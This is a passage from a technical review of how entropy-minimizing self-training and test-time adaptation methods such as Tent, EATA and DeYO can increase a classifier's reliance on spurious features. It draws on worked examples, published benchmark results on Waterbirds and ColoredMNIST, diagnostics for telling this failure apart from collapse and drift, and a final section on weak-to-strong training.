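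Tests on natural shifts are closer to practice, but nobody has planted a feature in them, so a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) compared several methods on medical images, text and other data. One task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no labelled data. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so colour is a plausible shortcut. Training without unlabelled data gave 82.0% accuracy on the new hospital, and Lee's version of pseudo-labelling gave 67.7%. On images from the original hospitals, pseudo-labelling was slightly better (91.3% against 90.6%), so source accuracy again did not predict the drop.

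This result doesn't hold for all self-training. Noisy Student, which trains a teacher to convergence before relabelling the data and uses heavily altered images for the student, reached 86.7% on the same task. The WILDS study suggests that refreshing pseudo-labels at every step might be harmful. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on coloured digits, where frequent relabelling gave better target accuracy in the same time. However, Noisy Student differs in more than its relabelling schedule, and accuracy on the new hospital varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 8 points both for ordinary pseudo-labelling and for training without unlabelled data.

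For text, the study used online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention, and a classifier might treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Pseudo-labelling additional comments changed worst-group accuracy from 66.6% to 66.9%, well within the variation between runs. Even with true labels for those comments, worst-group accuracy reached only 69.4%, so there was little room for self-training to improve it. The additional comments came from other articles rather than from the target, which makes this a weak test of adaptation.

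Entropy minimization can fail on tumour images without a planted correlation. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images from one hospital and adapted it to two others, each with about equal numbers of normal and tumour images. At one hospital, the classifier called 62.8% of the images normal before adaptation and 52.4% after. At the other, it called 85.0% normal before adaptation and 100% after. Nielen and colleagues explain these figures by a general drift of the tumour images across the decision boundary. A classifier that relied on stain colour could also show such a skew if the new hospital's stain resembled that of normal tissue in the source images.

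## Does this happen when deployed models adapt to incoming test data?

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled test data as they arrive, without using the source data. The best-known methods minimize entropy, so they can increase the model's reliance on a spurious feature in the same way as in the linear model. On two benchmarks with a planted spurious feature, these methods lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the unadapted model. Most evaluations instead use blurred or noisy photographs, on which these methods usually do well.

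### How Tent updates a model

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method in *Tent*. It changes only the network's normalization layers, which put each channel (one of the network's internal features) on a common scale. A normalization layer first computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. It then outputs a·x̄ + b, where a is a learned scale and b a learned shift. Tent runs as follows:

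1. Discard the values of μ and σ that the layers stored from the source data.
2. Run a batch of test images through the network, computing μ and σ from that batch at each layer.
3. Output the predictions and compute their entropy.
4. Move every a and b a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and leave all other weights alone.
5. Use the new values of a and b for the next batch, and continue for as long as data arrive.

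Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. They left the rest unchanged because the source data are no longer available, so the weights are the only record of what the model learned, and changing all of them could make the model drift away from its training.

Much of the improvement comes from step 2, before any entropy minimization. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, the source classifier had an error of 40.8%. Recomputing μ and σ reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. Subtracting the batch mean removes a change that affects all images alike, such as dimmer light, but not the influence of a tint that varies from image to image.

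Updating so few parameters can still increase reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose one channel responds to shape and another to tint, and the next layer adds them with fixed weights of 1 and 2. If an image activates both channels equally in favour of the predicted class, the gradient raises the tint channel's scale twice as much as the shape channel's. If both scales started at the same value, the model now relies more on tint, relative to shape, than it did before. Channels in real networks rarely separate features this cleanly, but the scales still control how much each channel contributes.

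Tent also failed on one of the harder shifts that Wang and colleagues tested, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where it increased the source classifier's error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, one pass through the target data reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

### Learning only from confident predictions

Later methods try to avoid such failures by choosing which images to learn from. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. It gives an image with entropy E the weight

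exp(E₀ − E) if E < E₀, and 0 otherwise

so it discards uncertain predictions and gives the most confident ones the most influence. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. The usual threshold E₀ is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes this is 0.28 nats, so a prediction passes only if its probability is at least 92%.

Niu, Wu and colleagues based the filter on an experiment with noisy photographs, on which the source classifier was 27.6% accurate. Adapting on low-entropy images helped more than adapting on high-entropy ones, and including the most uncertain images lowered accuracy. SAR, a 2023 method that Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended in *Adapt in the Wild*, is mainly meant to prevent collapse. It uses entropy to filter out images with large, noisy gradients, and steers the weights towards a region where small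 changes barely affect the loss.

An entropy filter keeps confident predictions whether the confidence comes from the shape or the tint. In the linear model, this can reverse the effect of adaptation. The table below uses the earlier domain in which every digit has a shape score of +1 or −1 and the tint is standard normal. The classifier puts equal weights on the two features, and its weight vector has length 2 so that a reasonable number of predictions pass the filter. The table shows the changes per unit of step size under true entropy, before any rescaling.

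| | All images | Images that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target images | 100% | 23% |
| Predictions that are correct | 84% | 99% |
| Change in w1 | +0.116 | +0.027 |
| Change in w2 | +0.068 | +0.034 |
| Colour's share of the weight | falls | rises |

The filter keeps images that are almost all correctly classified, yet training on them increases reliance on colour. Shape contributes only 1.41 to the logit, and an image needs 2.45 to pass. Every correctly classified image that passes must therefore have a tint that clearly supports its class. The filter discards nearly all images whose tint clashes with their shape, including the ones that would have pushed w2 down. (The calculation leaves out EATA's extra weight for confident images, which would favour colour slightly more.)

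The reversal depends on how confident the classifier already is. With weights of length 3, about 45% of the images pass the filter, and colour's share falls with or without filtering, though more slowly with it.

### A condition for harmful examples

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) analysed the problem for a linear classifier in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*. They call a test example harmful if an entropy step on it reduces the gap between the average logits of the two true classes. Their Proposition 1 states that an example with features x and pseudo-label ŷ (+1 or −1) is harmful if

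ŷ · x · (M₊ − M₋) < 0

where M₊ and M₋ are the average features of the two true classes in the target. The product of x and M₊ − M₋ is a dot product, so one multiplies them feature by feature and adds the results.

In the proof, an entropy step on the example adds a positive multiple of ŷ·x to the weights, which changes the logit of any other image x′ by the same multiple of ŷ·x·x′. Averaging this change within each true class and subtracting one average from the other gives the left-hand side of the condition, times that multiple. The example's confidence affects only the size of the multiple, so a confident example can be harmful too.

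Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1) using two features, the bird's shape (x1, with a weight of 1) and the amount of water in the background (x2, with a weight of 2). Let D1 and D2 be the waterbird average minus the landbird average for x1 and x2. In the target, the average shape score is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, so D1 = 2. The background correlation has reversed, with an average water score of −0.5 for waterbirds and +0.5 for landbirds, so D2 = −1.

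| | Clear waterbird, little water | Landbird against open water |
|---|---|---|
| Shape score x1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Water score x2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Predicted class | waterbird | waterbird |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| ŷ·(x1·D1 + x2·D2) | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Effect on the gap between classes | widens | narrows |

Both images pass EATA's filter, and the misclassified landbird has the lower entropy. Its gradient is smaller because the classifier's confidence is so high, but three such images outweigh the benefit of the clear waterbird.

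Lee, Jung and colleagues conclude that an example is harmful when features like the background influence its prediction much more than features like shape. This conclusion holds only if the correlation between background and class reverses in the target data. If the background is independent of the class there, D2 is zero and the background drops out of the condition for harm, so an example is harmful only if its shape is evidence against the predicted class.

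Proposition 1 also doesn't account for all of the harm. In the filtered digits above, nearly every image counts as harmless because its shape supports the predicted class. Training on these images raises w1, which widens the gap between the class averages. But it raises w2 more, so the logits within each class spread out faster than the gap widens, and the two classes overlap more. A test for harmful examples would also have to measure this spread.

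### Results on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

Lee, Jung and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets with planted correlations. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test set has no such correlation. In ColoredMNIST, another two-class version of the coloured digits, the colour matches the class in 80% of training images but only 10% of test images, so the correlation reverses.

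In the worst Waterbirds group, predictions were least accurate on the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions suggest a reason. These regions were mainly on the bird for very confident correct predictions, but were more often in the background for very confident errors.

This is consistent with the finding by Wang and colleagues that confident predictions are more often right overall. When the background matches the bird, both support the same class, so the prediction is confident and usually correct. In the worst group, they support different classes. The background then reduces the margin of a correct prediction, while an error can be very confident if the bird is small or hard to see. Correct predictions from the other groups can hide this pattern in the overall average.

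The next table gives accuracy before and after adaptation. DeYO, the method that Lee, Jung and colleagues propose, also scores how much each prediction depends on the object's shape.

| | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
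| EATA | 60.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% | 52.4% |
| SAR | 58.4% | 12.4% | 82.6% | 53.4% |
| DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

Tent, EATA and SAR all lowered worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST. On Waterbirds, their average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, while worst-group accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points. Two other methods that use altered copies of each image also had lower worst-group accuracy than the unadapted model. One of them, SENTRY, raised average accuracy on Waterbirds to 85.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 60.9%. On ColoredMNIST, only DeYO had a worst-group accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

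Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a higher learning rate in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* and found the same pattern. Tent raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.8% to 83.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0%. On ColoredMNIST, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 9.0%. EATA and SAR also had lower worst-group accuracy than the unadapted model on both datasets.

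The Waterbirds result is more informative for the theory than the ColoredMNIST result. ColoredMNIST reverses the correlation, and its source classifier is wrong on about 80% of the worst group, so adaptation starts from very poor pseudo-labels there. Waterbirds is closer to the case Chen and colleagues analysed, because the background no longer predicts the class. Its source classifier is also right on 83% of the test images, about the same as the ten-digit network that adaptation improved in their experiment. Tent still lowered accuracy on the worst group, so decent average accuracy and an uninformative background are not enough to make adaptation safe.

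Greater reliance on the background is a likely explanation for the drop, but the table doesn't rule out other causes. It has no row for a model that only recomputes μ and σ, so some of the drop could come from that step. A general drift towards predicting one class could also lower accuracy in one group and raise it in others.

### How much of the harm comes from the filter

The filter's own contribution varies. On ColoredMNIST, worst-group accuracy fell by 2 points with EATA and 10 with Tent, so a method with a filter did less damage than one without. On Waterbirds, EATA did slightly worse than Tent. The two methods differ in other ways too, so a better test is to add an entropy filter to Tent and leave everything else unchanged. When Lee, Jung and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, accuracy went from 55.3% to 54.9%, a negligible change. (They label these figures as averages, but the values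 match worst-group accuracy in their main results.)

The filter reduced accuracy more when combined with their shape score. Selecting images by the shape score alone gave 66.6% accuracy, and adding the entropy filter reduced this to 62.6%. When the method's weighting of images was included, adding the filter reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 73.1%. One likely reason is that the entropy filter removes uncertain images that the shape score would have kept, such as waterbirds whose shape supports the right class but whose background supports the wrong one. On ColoredMNIST, Lee, Jung and colleagues turned off entropy filtering in their own method, so low-entropy selection did not contribute to its success there.

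Nguyen Phuong and colleagues checked how many of the selected images each method had classified correctly. They report the images used for adaptation, and the correct ones among them, as shares of the whole test set. Dividing one by the other gives the accuracy of the selection:

| | ColoredMNIST | Office-Home | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA, share of images used | 15.6% | 29.7% | 11.7% |
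| EATA, correct among those used | 68% | 49% | 60% |
| SAR, share of images used | 19.6% | 31.8% | 13.1% |
| SAR, correct among those used | 62% | 59% | 63% |
| DeYO, share of images used | 18.8% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| DeYO, correct among those used | 77% | 63% | 67% |

Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage.

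A filter is useful if the model is more accurate on the images it selects than on all the images. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted networks averaged at most 40%, so an accuracy of 60% or more among the selected images is a clear improvement. On ColoredMNIST, the unadapted model was right on 63% of all images, so EATA's selection was only slightly better than a random one and SAR's was no better. On Office-Home, EATA's selected images were less accurately classified than the unadapted model's average of 59%. These comparisons are approximate because the model changes while it adapts, but they suggest that low entropy is a useful sign of a correct prediction on damaged photographs and a poor one under some other shifts.

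Nguyen Phuong and colleagues found a similar problem on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. DeYO selected 28% of the test images for adaptation, but only 15% were both selected and correctly classified. If both figures are shares of the whole test set, as in the table, just over half of the selected predictions were right. The unadapted model's average accuracy on PACS was 72%. These figures are for DeYO's combined selection rule, so they don't show how well an entropy filter would work alone. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues suggest that predictions in such datasets often depend on texture or fine detail, which the shape score doesn't assess well.

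A selection can also be unsafe even when nearly all its predictions are correct. In the linear example, 99% of the selected predictions were correct, but reliance on colour still rose. A better check would also compare how often the background matches the predicted class in the selected images with how often it does in the whole test set. This would be easy to compute on datasets with group labels, such as Waterbirds.

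### Why image corruptions miss the problem

Image corruptions such as blur and noise don't break the link between background and class. A waterbird photographed on water is still on water in the blurred picture. A model can therefore still benefit from using the background, and a method that makes the model rely on the background more may even score higher.

In experiments by Lee, Jung and colleagues, Tent raised accuracy on the most heavily damaged ImageNet-C images from 18.0% to 43.1%, EATA raised it to 47.8% and DeYO to 48.6%. DeYO beat EATA by less than one point there, but by 21.5 points in the worst Waterbirds group. ImageNet-C results alone can therefore be misleading, because they give little reason to avoid EATA.

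The early papers mostly tested on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues also tested on changes of digit style and a shift from computer-generated to real street scenes. Niu, Wu and colleagues used two corruption benchmarks and a set of artistic renderings. Neither group built a test in which a spurious correlation from the training data disappears or reverses.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares ten methods on a common benchmark that includes correlation shifts, in which a feature's relation to the label changes between training and testing. No existing method handled every common type of shift, even with well-chosen settings and a suitable starting model, and correlation shifts were among those on which the methods still did poorly. This result is useful independent evidence because Zhao, Liu and colleagues were comparing existing methods, whereas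 Lee, Jung and colleagues were also presenting a new one.

Later studies cover more datasets, but not all of them report worst-group accuracy. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports both average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and also tests on PACS and three corruption benchmarks. Shamsi and colleagues added ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds in an appendix to their 2026 study, but reported only average accuracy, which can hide a drop in the worst group. In the repeated Waterbirds experiment, Tent raised average accuracy by almost two points but lowered worst-group accuracy by eight.

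*SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026) addresses a closely related problem, but it also tests its method only on three corruption benchmarks. The paper reports that repeatedly lowering the entropy of already confident predictions reinforced errors, so its method skips any batch with low average entropy. EATA instead learns from the images with the most confident predictions. With batches of 256, SPeaR had an error of 16.9% on CIFAR-10-C and EATA had 17.8%. The methods differ in many other ways, but two nearly opposite selection rules can evidently both do well on corrupted images. These tests don't show which rule is safer when a model's confidence comes from the background. Skipping confident batches may not help much then, because a batch with high average entropy can still contain many confident errors.

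The evidence on vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, has a similar gap. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared methods for adapting CLIP, one such model. Methods that update normalization layers, including SAR and DeYO, did much better on corruptions than on natural shifts or on telling similar categories apart. The paper attributes this to normalization, which corrects local image statistics well but helps less with more abstract changes. A background that no longer predicts the class is one such abstract change, so normalization would probably help little there. However, the comparison across these shifts doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on the background, so it can't show whether adaptation increases that reliance.

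## How can one tell this failure from other ways adaptation goes wrong?

Target accuracy can fall after adaptation even if the model relies no more on a spurious feature than before. The model may collapse to one class, the clusters of different classes may merge, or the model may drift slowly away from what it learned in the source domain. Its logits can also grow without changing any decision, which does not directly reduce accuracy but makes adaptation look more successful than it is.

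The linear model shows how some of these failures differ. Suppose shape adds 1.5 to the logit when the digit is high and subtracts 1.5 when it is low, and the tint adds variation with a standard deviation of 1. The table uses the surrogate loss to compare three changes that adaptation could make to this classifier.

| | Mean logit, high digits | Mean logit, low digits | Spread from tint | Images called "high" | Accuracy | Average loss |
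|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 50% | 93% | 0.30 |
| All logits doubled | +3 | −3 | 2 | 50% | 93% | 0.15 |
| Colour weight doubled | +1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.27 |
| 4 added to every logit | +5.5 | +2.5 | 1 | almost 100% | 50% | 0.07 |

All three changes lower the loss. The most damaging one lowers it the most and is also the easiest to notice, because almost every image now gets the same class. Doubling the colour weight is much harder to notice, because the classifier still divides the images evenly and the mean logits don't change.

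### Collapse and merged classes

Collapse drives entropy to zero, so the loss does not prevent it. As a model collapses, one class's share of the predictions approaches 100%. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues also tracked the length of the average logit vector divided by the length of the individual ones. This ratio approaches 1 when all images get similar logits. It would stay near zero for a classifier that used only colour, because the positive and negative logits would cancel in the average. A check for collapse would therefore miss that classifier.

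Merging begins before adaptation. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of internal features, and its last layer divides the space of embeddings into classes. After source training, the embeddings of each class form a cluster. Nielen and colleagues argue that a distribution shift can push part of one class's cluster across the boundary into another's. Entropy minimization then tightens the merged cluster while the misplaced images are still on the wrong side of the boundary, and in severe cases the model collapses.

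The sign of merging is a skew in the classes the model predicts before adaptation. At the hospital where a tumour classifier later collapsed, it initially labelled so few images as tumours that it must have missed at least 70% of the real ones. On photographs with heavy artificial fog, another classifier initially labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", although the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimization, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser". With moderate noise instead of fog, it initially overpredicted no class by more than a slight amount, and it didn't collapse.

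Nielen and colleagues call this skew the root cause of collapse. Four before-and-after cases can't establish that on their own, but giving each predicted class equal influence on the loss also prevented the collapses in their hospital experiments, which supports the claim.

Reliance on a spurious feature needn't skew predictions toward one class. A random tint, for example, makes the classifier label about as many low digits "high" as high digits "low". The two failures can occur together when the spurious feature favors the same class in every target image. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes photographs statistically similar to pictures of geysers. If so, the classifier was using mist as a cue for geysers, and the fog added that cue to every image. Subtracting the batch mean, as Tent does, could remove part of a change shared by all the images, but their network normalizes each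 image separately.

### Logits that grow without changing decisions

Chen, Niu and colleagues measured logit growth in networks with a fixed last layer, although Press and colleagues considered such growth unlikely in most test-time adaptation because that layer stays fixed. Larger scales in the normalization layers can lengthen the embeddings that enter the last layer, which makes the logits grow too.

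Chen, Niu and colleagues found that, on artificially brightened photographs, Tent eventually brought entropy close to zero while the logit vectors grew longer and aligned towards one class. Accuracy didn't improve over the first 250 batches. Logit growth and the early stages of collapse can therefore happen together.

Dividing all the adapted logits by a constant that restores their original average length shows whether adaptation only scaled them up by a common factor. If it did, every image's probabilities return to their old values. In the table, this undoes the doubling of all logits but not the doubling of the colour weight, because the tint still counts for twice as much relative to shape as it did before adaptation.

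In a real network, logit vectors rarely grow uniformly. An update that lengthens one image's logit vector also changes those of other images, by different amounts and sometimes in the wrong direction. When Chen, Niu and colleagues adapted networks only to lengthen the logit vectors, accuracy fell to zero in every model. Lengthening can therefore do harm even though uniform rescaling would be harmless, so a longer logit vector is a reason to look for other failures.

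### Slow drift

Accuracy can rise for a while and then fall as adaptation continues. Press and colleagues found this pattern when they ran Tent for 50,000 steps on several sets of damaged photographs, and the turning point depended on the data. To find out what changed, they grouped the embeddings of 16 broad kinds of object into clusters. They measured how compact and well separated the clusters were, and how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of the same kinds of object in undamaged photographs.

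The clusters became more distinct in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell, so more distinct clusters don't show that adaptation is working. The distance from the undamaged photographs was more informative. It changed little while accuracy rose and grew while accuracy fell, and larger growth went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). This is an association across datasets, so it doesn't show that the distance causes the loss.

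Drift can also be mild. In a test by Chen, Niu and colleagues, Tent's accuracy fell from 47.9% in the first pass through the test images to 45.5% in the third and 41.3% in the fifth, which was still well above the unadapted model's 29.9%.

A slow decline doesn't rule out growing reliance on a spurious feature. A network could gain accuracy at first by adjusting to blur while relying more on the background, and the harm from that reliance could later outweigh the gain. The distance measure might also miss this reliance. If a waterbird photographed on land moves into the landbird cluster, its embedding may end up close to ordinary source images of the wrong class.

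### Why the entropy value is no diagnosis

In the random-seed experiment by Shamsi and colleagues, described earlier, two runs with almost equal entropies had accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%. The least accurate run had the highest entropy and the second least accurate had the lowest, so choosing the run at either extreme would have given a poor result.

The distance the weights had moved was no better a guide to accuracy, at 0.92 for the most accurate run and 0.90 for the least accurate. The final weights were about 0.5 apart on average, so the runs had reached different solutions with similar entropies. All five runs still beat the unadapted model's 27.1%, so adaptation helped each of them, but by different amounts.

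### Holding the signal fixed

The recolouring test mentioned earlier measures reliance on a known feature directly. Chen and colleagues ran it on the two-class coloured digits:

1. Take one greyscale test image and tint it 1,000 times, drawing each tint from the target distribution.
2. Record the source classifier's logit for each version, and compute the mean and standard deviation.
3. Repeat with the adapted classifier, and compare the two results.

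The mean reflects how the classifier responds to the shape, and the standard deviation reflects how much the tint moves the logit. If adaptation works as the theory predicts, the mean keeps its sign and moves further from zero, while the standard deviation shrinks. All three conditions held for 9,251 of the 10,000 test images.

| Effect of adaptation on the prediction | Images | Images that fit the theory | Share |
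|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 349 | 271 | 78% |
| Right before, wrong after | 86 | 45 | 52% |
| No change in correctness | 9,565 | 8,935 | 93% |

The high overall figure comes mostly from images that were right both before and after adaptation, or wrong both times. The theory also explains most of the corrections, but only about half of the new errors. For the other 41 new errors, the mean may have changed sign or the tint's influence may have grown.

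The conditions are stricter than necessary to test for reduced reliance. If the mean doubles and the standard deviation rises by 10%, the tint matters less relative to shape, yet the image counts as an exception. A better measure of reliance is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. This ratio stays the same when all the logits grow by the same factor, and it rises when the classifier relies more on colour. In a collapse, the means of both classes move to the same side of zero. In a merger, many of one class's means are on the wrong side before adaptation starts.

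The test doesn't need target labels, but the tester must know the spurious feature and be able to change it separately. A tint is easy to change, and for Waterbirds one could paste the same bird onto many backgrounds. Changing hair colour in a photograph of a face is harder, because editing may leave traces that affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues used the test only where target accuracy rose. It confirmed that adaptation had reduced reliance on the spurious feature there, but it hasn't yet been tried on their ten-digit failure.

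### Accuracy by group and by entropy

With target labels and a record of the spurious attribute, one can compute accuracy in every group, but worst-group accuracy alone can't identify the failure. For example, suppose a bird's shape adds 1.5 to the logit in favour of the right class, its background adds 1 in favour of the class it usually goes with, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Compare two cases, one where adaptation doubles the influence of the background and one where it adds a constant of 1 in favour of "landbird".

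| Group | Before | Background counts twice as much | Drift towards "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Waterbird on land | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Landbird on land | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 69% | 31% | 93% |

Worst-group accuracy falls to 31% in both cases, but the other groups change differently. Greater reliance on the background lowers accuracy in both groups where bird and background do not match, whereas the drift lowers it in both groups of waterbirds and raises it in both groups of landbirds. The cause of the drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, described earlier, is therefore somewhat uncertain. Reporting accuracy for all four groups before and after adaptation would remove much of that uncertainty.

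A different kind of evidence comes from sorting the target images by prediction entropy, dividing them into equal groups and computing each group's accuracy. Normally, confident (low-entropy) predictions are more often right. In the noisy photographs used by Press and colleagues, the 45% of images that the model classified correctly had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, so the misclassified images averaged about 3.7.

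In the worst group of Waterbirds, by contrast, the most confident predictions were the least accurate. This pattern appears only when predictions are compared within groups. Such a reversal shows that something misleading is raising the model's confidence, but it doesn't identify the cause. Merged clusters could also produce it, if many images of one class lay deep inside another class's region.

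### Heat maps

Heat maps require no target labels, and they can reveal a feature that nobody suspected. If the most influential regions move from the bird to the water during adaptation, the model has probably come to rely more on the background.

The method works only when the signal and the spurious feature occupy different parts of the image. In a coloured digit, shape and colour share the same pixels, so the heat map could look identical whichever one the classifier used. Likewise, a map centred on a bird doesn't show whether the model used its shape or the colour of its feathers.

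Heat maps also show where the influence lies more clearly than how strong it is. Two maps may look alike even though the background has become important enough to change the prediction. Someone also has to decide which images to examine and whether a marked region is relevant to the task. Heat maps are therefore better for identifying a possible spurious feature than for measuring how much the model relies on it. The fixed-signal test can measure that reliance once the feature is known.

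### What can be done without labels or a suspected feature

The tests differ in what the user has to know:

| Test | Target labels needed? | Spurious feature known? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the predicted classes | No, but rough true shares help | No |
| Length of the logits | No | No |
| Distance from source embeddings | No, but source images or their averages are needed | No |
| Heat maps | No | Not to make them, but to interpret them |
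| Fixed-signal test | No | Yes |
| Accuracy by entropy level | Yes | Only for comparisons within groups |
| Accuracy in each group | Yes | Yes |

Without labels or a suspected spurious feature, one can still detect collapse, excessive logit growth and, if the true class shares are roughly known, the skew in predictions that comes with merging classes. But a model can come to rely more on a spurious feature while all of these measures look normal. A classifier that uses shape and one that uses tint can even produce the same distribution of logits, in which case no statistic of that distribution can distinguish them.

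Press and colleagues propose a further check. They adapt the model and count how many of 1,000 images change predicted class, giving more weight to those whose initial predictions were confident. They then use a curve fitted on labelled datasets to convert this weighted count into an estimate of the unadapted model's accuracy. Fewer changes give a higher estimate, on the reasoning that adaptation changes few predictions when the images already form good clusters.

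Across 23 image datasets, the average error of the estimate was 5.75 percentage points, but it was 18 points on one dataset and almost 22 on another. It was 6.9 points on a benchmark that tests the influence of image backgrounds, so the method doesn't always fail when spurious features are involved. But it would fail for a classifier that used only colour. Adaptation would change none of that classifier's predictions, as in the earlier example with w1 = 0, and the method's curve maps this stability to an accuracy of about 76%, while the true accuracy is 50%. The estimate also describes the model before adaptation, so it can't show whether adaptation helped.

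A few target labels can show how much adaptation changed accuracy, because only images whose predicted class changed can affect the difference. On the two-class digits, the predicted class changed for only 435 of the 10,000 test images, and the net gain was 2.6 points. Labelling a random 100 of those 435 would have been enough to estimate that gain to within about 0.7 points, at the 95% level. If most of the images that went from right to wrong shared a tint or a background, that feature would be the one to vary in a fixed-signal test.

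## Does the bias carry over to models trained on another model's labels, or to language models trained on their own confidence?

A student model trained on a biased teacher's labels can inherit the teacher's errors, although it often ends up more accurate than the teacher. Similarly, training a language model on its own confidence reinforces the answers it already gives high probability, whether right or wrong. The language-model studies don't track a specific spurious feature, so they provide less evidence about the mechanism than the image experiments do.

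### A weaker teacher and a stronger student

In weak-to-strong training, a small teacher model learns a task from labelled data and then labels new data to train a larger, pretrained student model. The teacher stays fixed while the student learns, so there is no feedback loop as there is in self-training, but the student can still copy the teacher's mistakes.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei analyse this with a regression model. Core features plus random noise determine a numerical label, and separate background features show whether an example belongs to the majority or minority group. The minority makes up a share η_ℓ of the teacher's labelled data and a share η_u of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

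The true effect of a core feature doesn't depend on the background, but both the teacher and the student can represent such a dependence, and the teacher learns some from its noisy labels. The teacher's errors are smallest near the average background of its training data, just as a line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near their middle. In the simplest case, the student can't detect the background features that cause these errors, so it learns the teacher's answers averaged over the backgrounds in the unlabelled data. Averaging removes part of the teacher's error. The remaining error grows as the average background in the unlabelled data moves away from the average in the labelled data.

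With unlimited pseudo-labels, the errors in this case are proportional to

teacher: p + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · M

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M

Here η_t is the minority share in the test data, p is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and M is the squared distance between the two groups' average backgrounds, divided by the variance within a group. The student's gain is the teacher's error minus the student's error, so the gain shrinks as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. More pseudo-labels don't help, because they only reproduce the teacher's average error more precisely.

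The table applies the formulas to a balanced test set, with M = 20 and one background feature.

| Minority share, labelled data | Minority share, unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | Gain with variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 5.15 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 | 3.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 | −3.05 | 0.33 |

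The last column includes the variation in backgrounds that comes from mixing two groups. The derivation by Liu, Dong and Lei leaves this out and counts only the variation within a group. With this correction and a student that has no access to the background, a mismatch still reduces the gain, but the student never does worse than its teacher on a balanced test for any minority shares up to 50%. The claim that the gain shrinks is therefore more robust than the claim that it can turn negative.

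A student can gain less over its teacher without relying more on the background. The teacher is the same in the first two rows, so the smaller gain in the second means the student is less accurate there. But in each row the student ignores the background and has the same error on the majority as on the minority.

The background in this model also never predicts the label, even in the labelled data, so it isn't a spurious feature like the tint. It misleads the teacher only because labelled examples are scarce and noisy. With unlimited labels, the teacher would learn the correct rule.

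### When balanced data reduce the gain

In the image experiments, the background or another attribute does predict the label. Besides Waterbirds, Liu, Dong and Lei used BFFHQ (faces, with age tied to gender), BG-COCO (cats indoors and dogs outdoors) and ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object, each with its usual background). They tested ten pairings of five pretrained vision models and varied the share of minority-group images in the unlabelled data.

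As noted earlier, more minority images tended to raise the student's gain under a balanced teacher and lower it under a biased one. The table shows how many of the ten pairs followed this pattern:

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: pairs whose gain rose (average / worst group) | Biased teacher: pairs whose gain fell (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 / 10 of 10 | 7 / 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 10 / 9 of 10 | 8 / 7 of 10 |
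| BG-COCO | 9 / 10 of 10 | 8 / 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 (average only) | 9 of 10 (average only) |

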